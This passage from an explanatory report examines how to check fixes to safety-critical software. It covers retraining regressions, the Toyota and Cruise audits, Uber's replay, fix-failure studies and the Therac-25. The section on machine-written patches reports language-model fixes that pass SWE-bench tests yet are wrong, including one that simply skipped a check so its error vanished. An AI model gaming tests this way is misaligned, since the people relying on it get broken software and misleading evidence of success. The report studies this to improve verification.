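Researchers call a case that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip. They measure how common these are with the negative flip rate:

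negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong after / all test cases

Yan and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after training the same kind of network twice:

| Training method | Error before | Error after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Stay close to the old network's outputs | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
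| Average several networks | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% |

With ordinary training, about 64 of every 1,000 pictures went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right, so the average hardly changed. The second method, which gives extra weight to pictures the old network got right, removed most of these new errors but slightly raised the overall error. Averaging several networks did better still but needed about 16 times as many parameters. When a far more accurate network replaced AlexNet, an old design, about 3% of cases still went from right to wrong.

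After an incident, a developer will often add new examples to the old data and train the network again. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that doing this in the straightforward way leads to a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Reviewers cannot safely check only borderline cases, because an update can break even cases the old network got right with high confidence, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes. An update can also make a network less robust, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). Developers can sometimes keep the old network running and choose between its answer and the new network's, an approach mentioned in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*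 (2026), but they need a reliable way to choose.

These rates come mostly from image classifiers, so they can't be used to predict how often a retrained robotaxi will get worse. In a related study of driving models, *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Chembu, Rao and colleagues compared the models with the general-purpose models they were built on. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about what causes a car to act as it does. Training for driving had apparently damaged this ability, although the size of the loss depended heavily on the training method.

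Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of the cases that a retrained network newly gets wrong, as well as its average score. They should ask for the same list when a developer changes the method behind a learned component, as Waymo did with prediction in a 2025 release. But a developer can list new errors only for scenes in its test set. If none of those scenes shows a police officer directing traffic, the new version could have stopped obeying hand signals without anyone noticing.

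## What have outside audits established, and what limited them?

Outside auditors have found faults that a developer's own engineers missed, and in one case identified the software errors that led a driverless car to drag a pedestrian. In the best-documented cases, however, nobody hired them to find out whether the changed software would repeat the failure. Their findings also depended on what the developer showed them.

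The longest public dispute over such an audit concerns Toyota. In 2010, NASA examined the company's throttle software and found no software cause for unintended acceleration in its cars. Three years later, an expert witness told a jury that he had found a software cause.

### NASA's four months with Toyota's code

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had sensors, a computer and a motor instead. Its software used the pedal's position to calculate how far to open the throttle, so it was a simple kind of decision code. Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration across all makes, 3,054 of them about Toyotas.

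NHTSA asked NASA's engineers whether electronics could be responsible for unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the engineers' access to the design and source code as unrestricted. According to its software appendix, the software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in two California offices that Toyota controlled, one of them at a law firm, on computers that Toyota supplied. The team had agreed not to take any code away. Toyota flew in specialists from Japan, and the team sent the company more than 100 formal requests for information.

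The team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose software had more than 280,000 lines. At the recommended 200 lines an hour, one person would need 1,400 hours to read it once, so the team relied heavily on automatic tools. Three programs searched the code for common mistakes. NASA's engineers say that the warnings from such tools overlap remarkably little, which is a good reason to use several and, by the logic of Ana and Ben's lists, to suspect that more faults remain. The team used a model checker on the parts that processed sensor signals and drove the throttle motor. It found some potential problems, but all required unrealistic delays, and the team could not connect any to unintended acceleration.

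NASA found no software error that met all four conditions needed to explain the complaints. Such an error would need a trigger, and it would have to affect the throttle without leaving a fault code or setting off any of the car's safe modes. It would also have to last for seconds or minutes, although the software refreshed most of its sensor and control data at least every 16 milliseconds.

The engineers found a physical fault in the pedal assembly from one complainant's car. A tin whisker (a hair-like metal crystal) had connected two sensor signals that should have been separate. With that short circuit, the car could respond jerkily and reach full throttle when the driver pressed the pedal slowly. But releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, so this fault alone did not explain the reports of cars that raced while the driver was braking.

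NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. But it also wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010, while owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if the electronics had caused every event that owners reported, only 0.025 events would have been expected during Toyota's tests.

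NASA reported that its search had found no electronic cause of unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. In a U.S. Department of Transportation statement announcing the result, Secretary Ray LaHood made a much stronger claim, declaring that "the verdict is in" and that no such cause existed.

### Barr's eighteen months

Lawyers for people suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (software built into a device to control it). Barr says in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that his team built on NASA's work and did several things NASA had not had time for.

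| | NASA, for NHTSA | Barr, for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Place | Offices controlled by Toyota | A secure room in Maryland |
| Code examined | Mainly the 2005 four-cylinder Camry | That car and other models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Monitor chip's code | Not examined | Examined |
| Running the software | Models of the software, bench simulators and car tests | Parts of the real code in a processor simulator, and car tests |
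| Result | No software cause found | Faults that Barr said could cause unintended acceleration |

The monitor chip is a second processor that checks the main one. Barr also examined the operating system, which decides when each part of the software runs.

Barr's slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, give the fullest public account of his findings. The Camry's software consisted of 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on the processor. One, which Barr calls Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open. If Task X stopped, another task would keep driving the throttle motor according to the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

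NASA had identified five safe modes that would limit the engine after a failure, but Barr found that all five were inside Task X and would stop if it stopped. The monitor chip might still cut the engine when it detected a change at the brake pedal. But if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the driver might have to lift their foot completely off the pedal before the chip would act, which few people would think to do in a runaway car.

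A task can stop if something corrupts the operating system's records in memory. Toyota protected many important values by storing a second copy of each and comparing the two. According to Barr, it had not protected the operating system's records or the throttle command in this way. He also said the code contained six types of programming fault that can corrupt memory.

One of these was stack overflow. The stack is an area of memory for temporary data, and if it fills up, the software can overwrite the memory next to it. Barr calculated that the Camry's software could use 94% of the stack's 4,096 bytes, even before he allowed for functions that call themselves.

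Engineers on both sides of the litigation tested what happened when individual tasks stopped in real Camrys. In one test, a car with its cruise control set at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no safe mode acted for 30 seconds. Barr combined the results with his reading of the code and concluded that 15 of the 24 tasks could stop undetected. Any number of tasks could also stop together, which gives 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Barr argued that with so many combinations, Toyota could not have shown by testing that the software was safe, though his own team could not have tested them all either.

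### Did a fault cause the crash?

The jury was deciding a case about a single crash in Oklahoma in September 2007, which injured the driver of a 2005 Camry, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. To connect the software to that crash, the plaintiffs needed to show that the code had faults, that such a fault could make a Camry accelerate, and that one had done so that day. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first, and the evidence for the third is weaker still.

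The code almost certainly had faults. NASA's software appendix records more than 100 violations of Toyota's own rule that code must specify what to do when no listed case applies, and 200 functions longer than 75 lines. Barr checked the code against MISRA-C, a set of programming rules for vehicle software, and counted more than 80,000 violations. Such counts are weak evidence of danger, and NASA notes that breaking Toyota's rules does not automatically imply risk. A Toyota witness accepted in his deposition that any software has bugs, and said the issue was whether a particular bug was an "important material bug".

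The car tests are good evidence that a Camry could accelerate if Task X stopped, but much weaker evidence of how often Task X stopped by itself, because the engineers had stopped it deliberately. Barr gave the jury several ways memory corruption might happen, but his slides contain no estimate of how often it did. Toyota's expert replied that the system had layers of protection, including the monitor chip's brake check. Barr answered that the layers had gaps, and that a safety feature should not depend on the driver acting after the car has started to accelerate.

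To explain the crash itself, the plaintiffs relied mainly on ruling out other causes. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem, and photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal. The braking distance seemed too long for a car with a closed throttle. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle-safety consultancy, that skid marks showed the driver had been braking. Toyota blamed driver error, according to Koopman (2014), a software-safety academic who had testified for the plaintiffs.

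The car had not recorded the software's state at the time, so nobody could check it. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but he thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped. In October 2013 the jury accepted the plaintiffs' case, awarded $3 million in total and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". The company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

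The standard of proof in a civil trial is enough to decide compensation, but not enough for an engineer who has to prevent the next crash. If Toyota had repaired the most likely of Barr's suspected causes, memory corruption from another source could still have stopped Task X. A monitor chip that reset the main processor whenever the driver braked and the throttle stayed open would have protected against many causes at once. Barr says this would have cost nothing per car, since the chip already had the necessary inputs and enough spare memory.

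NASA and Barr disagree less than the headlines suggested. NASA had not ruled out a software fault and had not examined the Oklahoma crash. Barr had more time and access to more of the code, and he proposed a mechanism that NASA had listed only as hypothetical. They disagree mainly about whether the Camry's protections worked, partly because of information Toyota supplied.

### Facts that NASA took on trust

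NASA's report describes hardware that could detect and correct memory errors, which was an important part of its case that corrupted data was unlikely to open the throttle unnoticed. According to Barr, the main processor's memory had no such protection, and NASA believed otherwise because someone had told it so. He also says Toyota told NASA that the software used only 41% of the stack, less than half of his own figure.

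Barr was working for Toyota's opponents, so his account of what the company told NASA needs some caution. But NASA's text confirms that its engineers thought the memory protection was there. An auditor could, in principle, check that kind of fact on the circuit board without reading any code.

Toyota's witness testified that the company neither received the monitor chip's source code nor reviewed its design. Denso, a supplier, had the code. Toyota could therefore give NASA everything it had and still leave out the software that was supposed to detect the main processor's errors. Robot developers also buy sensors, motor controllers and sometimes trained networks from suppliers, so an auditor who is promised full access needs to ask which parts the developer can't inspect.

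NASA also chose to limit its review. It did not examine possible faults in timing margins or Toyota's processes for managing hazards. It decided not to investigate how the parts were manufactured because it had no car that repeated the problem. These choices were reasonable for a team with a few months, and NASA disclosed them, but they make "NASA found nothing wrong with the software" a poor summary of its review.

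### Two reviews of the Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise commissioned Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and hired Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, to examine what Cruise had told regulators and the public.

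According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. It hit her from the front but wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map data also contributed, because it kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

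This trace is useful because, unlike Barr's, it identifies particular errors in the car's behaviour on the day. Cruise says the trace matches the company's own analysis. That agreement is reassuring, but both analyses depended on data recorded by Cruise's car.

The finding also leaves open whether a car should move at all after touching a pedestrian, which is a decision for whoever writes the specification. By Cruise's account, the software registered a side impact with a pedestrian and responded by driving on and pulling over. Even if the collision had been a side impact, the car would have moved while an injured person was next to it or under it. Better classification of collisions would remove the cause Exponent identified, but it would not change how the car responds to a side impact.

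Exponent's task was to explain the accident. Cruise itself, which filed a recall in November 2023, said that a software update had addressed the underlying issues. Finding out whether the updated car would drag another person would have required a further test, such as simulating collisions from different angles, with the victim ending up in different places.

Quinn Emanuel's investigation was much larger. The firm's lawyers had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents, according to the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. They interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. They found that over 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a full video of the accident at those meetings, but poor internet connections interrupted the video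 in three of them, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The lawyers attributed this to poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

The lawyers said that the safety of Cruise's cars and operations was outside their mandate and was a matter for people with engineering expertise. That limit was sensible for a law firm, but it means the interviews and documents provide evidence about Cruise's candour and almost none about its software. Cruise released both reviews under the heading "third-party findings", so a reader could easily have assumed that outsiders had checked the cars.

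The lawyers' review was incomplete even on its own subject. They did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had withheld facts, and a forensic search could not establish which video the Californian department had seen. Smith writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors, its parent company. General Motors was also a client of the law firm.

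### Who chose the question, and who paid

Clients set the scope of an audit before the auditors see any code. NHTSA asked NASA about one electronic system. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to know whether that system had a defect, and Cruise and General Motors asked Quinn Emanuel about communications. A client can later present an honest answer to a narrow question as the answer to a broader one.

Payment affects which findings reach the public, though it does not make a finding false. Lawyers who dislike their expert's findings can usually look for another expert, and a company can keep a disappointing private audit to itself. Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages because clients with a lot at stake paid for that depth, and those clients stood to gain if he found a defect. Exponent has worked on the other side of such disputes, and one of its engineers was Toyota's software expert in the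 Oklahoma trial.

Engineering standards do grade independence, though mainly by where the assessor sits in an organisation. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The required grade rises with the safety integrity level (SIL), a measure of how much the system must reduce risk. At SIL 1, an independent person may assess the software, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, has four grades:

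| Grade | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends a check; if one takes place, someone other than the author must do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct manager |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

Ordinary peer review meets independence grade I1 under ISO 26262. The standard requires I3 for the safety assessment of a system at ASIL D, its most demanding risk level. A separate department of the same company can meet I3, and so can a firm that the developer selects and pays. The grades help prevent a project manager from overruling a reviewer, but they do much less to keep an auditor's judgment from being influenced by the hope of being hired again.

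Edge Case, a safety engineering firm, recently audited Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas. According to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the auditors spent three months on Aurora's safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough, with evidence for each step. They compared it with federal guidance and industry standards including ISO 26262, and judged it "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

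Edge Case's favourable judgement is about Aurora's argument and how well Aurora maintains it. Such an audit can expose a missing hazard analysis or an unsupported claim, which a test drive would not. The judgement is weaker evidence about how the lorries will behave, particularly because Edge Case examined the argument's overall structure but only a representative sample of the evidence.

Suppose a safety case cites 1,000 test results, one of which is wrong in a way that matters. A random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of missing it. If 20 of the results are wrong, the sample still has about a 35% chance of missing them all. Auditors can improve their chance of finding an error by concentrating on the riskiest claims. A reader needs to know how large the sample was and who selected it.

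Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. To its credit, Aurora disclosed this, and it said that he had no part in selecting the project and did not review or influence the findings. Even if he did not interfere directly, the auditors were in the awkward position of assessing the work of someone who helps govern their own firm. A second audit by a firm without that connection would be more persuasive.

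### Running the code and checking the auditors

An auditor who can run the software can test explanations as well as propose them. Barr's team ran parts of the Camry's code in a simulator, and the car tests confirmed a suspicion about Task X. NASA's engineers tested complete cars and bench simulators but could not observe the inside of the engine computer as it ran, so they built models of the software and checked them against the hardware's behaviour. This worked well for questions about the modelled functions but was less likely to expose a fault in an operating system that nobody had modelled.

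The auditors of Toyota's software also had few records to work from. NASA reported that even a restart of the main processor left no trace in the event recorder. An audit can go further with better records. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an incident involving OpenAI's software agents and could examine records of the agents' messages and reasoning.

These audits were also hard for outsiders to check. NASA published its software appendix with passages blanked out, including part of the description of the tasks. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. Barr's full report remained within the court system. In Ladkin (2013), *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a safety specialist who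 had read part of Barr's testimony said he still had no clear idea what the inspection had identified.

Toyota also attacked Barr's evidence in court, but the objection on record is procedural. Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, reported that the company asked a federal court to exclude his report from another case, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers were using it to introduce a new theory. One of the lawyers replied that Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony. This exchange does not help an engineer decide whether Barr was right about the stack.

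Exponent's report on Cruise has a similar problem. Smith found that many paragraphs and figures were blacked out, even the number of exterior camera views. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but auditors could list the software version they examined, the parts they could not see, and the results of each test without revealing any code. An outside engineer could then at least judge what the conclusions cover.

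### NHTSA's questions to rival manufacturers

Regulators can get evidence from a developer's competitors, which private auditors seldom can. During its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, NHTSA sent detailed questions to other carmakers. The agency calls this a "peer review", but the other companies answer questions about their own cars and do not examine Tesla's code. NHTSA then compares the designs.

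The reply from Volkswagen (2021) reproduces NHTSA's questions. The agency asked where drivers could use each system and what prevented them from using it elsewhere. It also asked how the car checked that the driver was paying attention, how long it waited before giving a warning, and what it did if the driver ignored one. Other questions covered the objects the system could detect, including emergency vehicles at the roadside, and every relevant change since production began.

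Comparing manufacturers is a good way to expose an unusual design choice. If several lock out a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings and one does not, investigators can ask that company why. Comparison can also rebut a claim that a hazard is unavoidable with current technology. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it described Tesla as an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use widely. Comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the manufacturers shared.

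Crash counts are harder to compare than designs. Volkswagen identified three reports alleging a crash with its systems and two alleging an injury. Those numbers mean little without the distance people drove with the systems switched on, so NHTSA also asked for that. Manufacturers also differ in how they learn of crashes. Volkswagen found its cases by searching complaints, claims and field reports. Its event recorders stored about five seconds of data in a crash and could be read only with physical access to the car, and none of its systems could record video. A company whose cars report crashes automatically will find more of them, and may look worse than a competitor that relies on customer complaints.

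NHTSA also asked Volkswagen whether it tested software updates differently from first releases, and how it compared a feature's performance on the road with what its designers had intended. Volkswagen answered both questions but marked those pages confidential.

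## What can tests show about a fix before release?

Tests before release can show that a change stops a known failure, both in the situation where someone was hurt and in many others. They cannot cover situations nobody thought to test, and simulated tests depend on guesses about how people will react to the changed robot. Outside auditors usually look for causes, so developers tend to test their own fixes.

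### Six tests and what each one adds

Suppose a robotaxi has driven round a stopped school bus. Its engineers believe that a passing lorry hid the bus's flashing red lights and that the software then forgot about them. Their fix makes the software remember the lights for ten seconds after it loses sight of them. They could test it in this order:

| Test and expected result | What that result adds |
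|---|---|
| The old software drives round the bus in the recorded scene | The test reproduces the failure |
| The new release waits in the same scene | Something in the new release prevents the failure |
| The new release without the fix drives round the bus again | The fix prevents it, rather than some other change |
| The new release waits when speed, distance, lighting and timing vary | The fix does not depend on the details of one recording |
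| It behaves correctly in scenes written by people who did not write the fix | The fix copes with situations its authors may not have imagined |
| It passes the full regression suite (the developer's stored tests of behaviour that was already right) | The fix has not broken anything the suite covers |

The test needs to include the old software, even though engineers already know that it failed on the road. If the old software also waits for the bus in the test, the new software's success there doesn't show that the fix works. The test may have left out a condition that contributed to the failure, such as a slow camera, an outdated map or a delay in the car's computer.

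Some failures also happen only in some runs. If the old software drives round the bus in three of every ten runs, a useless fix will pass a single run 70% of the time. It will pass ten runs in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so the engineers need to repeat the test.

Testing the release without the fix matters because a new release usually contains many other changes. If the car still waits, one of those changes may be the reason, such as a retrained network that recognises the bus sooner. The car has improved, but the engineers have lost their main evidence for what went wrong, and the next retraining could undo the improvement. When the fix is itself a retrained network, the engineers have to retrain it without the new examples, preferably several times.

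The people who wrote the fix will naturally test it with lorries. A colleague might instead test a scene in which the bus switches off its lights behind the lorry and drives away, to see whether the car stays there because its code still records the lights as on. Such scenes are no longer independent tests once the engineers start adjusting the fix to pass them, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

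### Coverage and disruption

*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) defines two ways to judge a fix. Coverage is the extent to which a fix correctly handles all inputs that could trigger the fault, and disruption is the set of new errors it introduces. An ideal fix has full coverage and no disruption, but programmers usually rerun the program only on the input that exposed the fault, and move on if it works.

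The robotaxi's engineers could estimate both by running the old and new software on the same 1,000 variations of the bus scene. The results might be:

| | New software right | New software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old software wrong (220 scenes) | 205 | 15 |
| Old software right (780 scenes) | 776 | 4 |

The fix prevents 205 of the 220 failures, or 93%, but causes failures in four scenes that previously passed. Reporting only that total failures fell from 220 to 19 would hide those four. The 93% applies only to these 1,000 scenes. If the engineers generated few scenes with long lorries or traffic jams, the fix could prevent a much smaller share of failures on real roads.

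Gu and colleagues describe a fault in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code, that took three fixes in three months. The first fix missed one kind of function call, and the programmer had admitted in a comment that he didn't know how to handle it. The second handled that case but failed the regression tests. The third worked, and the final patch was under 100 lines long. Even a small fix can therefore miss a case, and correcting that can break something that worked before.

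### Replay after the robot changes course

Replaying a recording works well until the new software does something different from the old. After that, the people in the recording are still reacting to what the old software did.

A van behind the robotaxi might have moved up into the space it left when it drove round the bus. If the new software keeps the robotaxi where it was, the recorded van will drive into it in the replay. The engineers therefore have to replace the recorded van with a simulated one and decide how its driver behaves. If their simulated drivers always wait, the test cannot reveal that a stationary robotaxi tempts people to overtake it and pass the children. A robotaxi that stops too sharply will also look safe if the simulated drivers always brake in time.

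The sensor data has to change too. A car that stops earlier records the street from a place where the real car never stopped, so the simulator must generate new camera images and laser measurements. As with edited scenes, small flaws in those images may affect a learned component.

Knowing exactly when the new software first acted differently is therefore useful, because results from before that moment rest on real data. For anything later, engineers can repeat the scene with simulated drivers who are patient, distracted or aggressive and see whether the outcome changes. They can also compare the simulated drivers with real ones, for example by checking how often each group brakes late behind a stopped car. A test track with a dummy provides real sensor data, but the dummy also follows a script, so the test can't show how a real person would behave.

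### Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash

The NTSB asked Uber what difference its later changes would have made in Tempe, where the original software had identified the danger too late. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. According to Uber, the software would also have predicted that she would cross the car's path and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

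This part of the replay is fairly persuasive because it comes before the new software changes the car's movement, so it required no invented data. Four seconds before impact, at 44 mph, the car would have been about 79 metres away. It could have stopped in time by braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the limit Uber had set for the old software. The pedestrian might have hurried or hesitated when she saw the car slow down, but with that much room the conclusion does not depend heavily on her reaction.

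The replay shows much less about which change helped. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it no longer held back braking for one second in an emergency. It could brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent, and it could increase its braking four times as quickly. It also contained other changes, and the NTSB does not describe any runs in which Uber removed the changes one at a time.

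Keeping the tracking history would help the software predict where the pedestrian was going, but another change probably explains why the new version recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old version never did. The new software would have started braking gently and early, so its new emergency rules probably never came into play. Uber's re-run therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of removing the one-second delay. To test that, Uber could have hidden the pedestrian from the software until about a second and a half before impact.

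Uber had added the delay because of false alarms. It told the NTSB that removing the delay, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms or the hard braking they caused. But its cars were then limited to 25 mph in testing. They had returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and the limit still applied at the end of August 2019. With the same braking, a car needs about three times as far to stop from 44 mph as from 25 mph. At the higher speed it has to react to objects that are further away, about which its sensors have less information, so it could well have more false alarms.

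### How often fixes are wrong

Faulty fixes are common even in mature software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) covers repairs to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, 39% of the fixes were incorrect. A robot's decision code usually runs many tasks at once, so the 39% figure may be more relevant to some incidents.

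Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This fits the evidence that reviewers struggle with unfamiliar code, but to know whether unfamiliarity made the fixes worse, we would also need to know how many correct fixes came from developers new to the files.

Gu and colleagues counted differently. They looked for bugs that developers had marked as fixed and later reopened, and read the comments to find out why. Reopened bugs made up 4% to 7% of all bugs in three projects:

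| Project | Bugs in total | Reopened | Share of reopened bugs due to a bad fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,200 | 377 | 66% |
| AspectJ | 2,162 | 86 | 73% |
| Rhino | 847 | 38 | 80% |

Gu and colleagues found 1,977 bad fixes among the 31,201 bugs in the whole Apache database, and another 830 reports that duplicated them. They emphasise the combined figure, which is 9% of all the bugs. Without the duplicates, it is about 6%. Both figures probably understate how common bad fixes are, because people do not always reopen the original report when a fix fails. They are also shares of all reported bugs, whereas Yin and colleagues' percentages are shares of fixes, so the two studies do not conflict.

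Linux developers follow a stricter process for security faults than for ordinary ones, but they still produce incomplete fixes, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025). None of these studies covers robots, and the rates could be higher or lower for a robotaxi. But the studies are still a good reason to doubt a fix whose only evidence is a successful replay of the incident.

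### Machine-written patches that pass the tests

Language models now write many software fixes, and researchers have measured how often these fixes pass their tests but are still wrong. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that people checked. A tool receives the faulty code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes at least one test that the old code failed and, where available, some tests that the old code already passed. This resembles replaying an incident and then running part of a regression suite.

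In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three tools. The patches had passed the benchmark, which ran only the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the same problem. When the researchers ran all the projects' test files, 7.8% of the patches failed. A developer that runs only the school-bus tests after a school-bus fix could miss errors in the same way.

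They then used a language model to write tests that would show differences between each machine-written patch and the human fix. The two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected by hand 77 of the patches that differed and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

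In one case, a geometry program rejected valid points because its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly flagged them when a certain setting was off. The human developers repaired the check. A machine-generated patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the error message disappeared and the tests passed, but the program now accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. A robot developer would make the same mistake if they fixed a robot arm's false stops by turning off the person detector in the mode where the stops occurred.

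Other studies also found incorrect patches that passed their tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches from one tool, of which 12.75% were incorrect but passed. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used still stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading tools and lowered the top tool's score from 78.80% to 62.20%.

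Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, because a strict test can require one particular behavior where the problem's description allows several. These rates also come from different tools and methods than the rates for human fixes, so comparing them can't show whether people or machines write worse patches. But both sets of rates show that a substantial number of wrong fixes can pass a test suite good enough for everyday use.

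Yu and colleagues' method would be useful for robots too. They added tests for parts of the code that the old tests had missed, and created plausible but wrong patches to see which ones the tests would miss. The robotaxi's engineers could write a version that remembers the flashing lights for only one second, or one that remembers them only when a lorry is in the way. If either version passes every scene, the scenes are too weak to show that the real fix works.

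### The Therac-25 and the suspected switch

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It wasn't a robot in the everyday sense, but its software read sensors, moved equipment and decided whether to turn on a dangerous beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six major accidents between 1985 and 1987, four of which happened after AECL had announced a fix.

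The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each, and the computer read the turntable's position from three switches. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, so a turntable in the wrong position could give a patient a massive overdose. Earlier machines had used mechanical and electrical safeguards to prevent this, but AECL had replaced many of those safeguards with software checks.

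In July 1985, the machine at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator told it to proceed each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected that one of the turntable switches had briefly failed. Its engineers wired in the errors they suspected and found that a single wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. They changed the switch system to tolerate such an error and added a software check.

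AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet it admitted in its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think the figure may have come from multiplying the failure rates of the switch and other safeguards. Such a calculation would leave out any contribution the software made to the accident.

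The claim also made recurrence harder to notice. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modifications in early September 1985. That December, a patient there developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the patient was overdosed because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. AECL told the staff that the machine could not have caused the injury, and they recorded the cause as unknown.

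In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the hospital put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later, it gave another patient an overdose. Both patients died. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner report that the two found the failure depended on how fast she typed. If she changed the treatment from X-rays to electrons within about eight seconds, one part of the software moved the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL's engineer could reproduce the error only after Hager told him to type quickly.

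Another overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter increased on every pass through part of the code, but it could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the software skipped the check. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose.

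An FDA official thought the same counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner think software was probably responsible there, but they say nobody can determine which error. AECL's switch experiment showed only that a faulty switch could confuse the computer. To support its explanation, the company needed to reproduce the pauses, the "no dose" display and an overdose of similar size on an unmodified machine with that fault. It also needed to repeat the operator's actions many times on a machine with working switches. If that machine also gave an overdose, repairing the switches would not be enough.

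If the counter was responsible and each press of the button had a one-in-256 chance of coming when the counter was at zero, ten attempts at the second experiment would have missed the fault about 96% of the time. AECL would have needed about 770 attempts, with the turntable in the dangerous position each time, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

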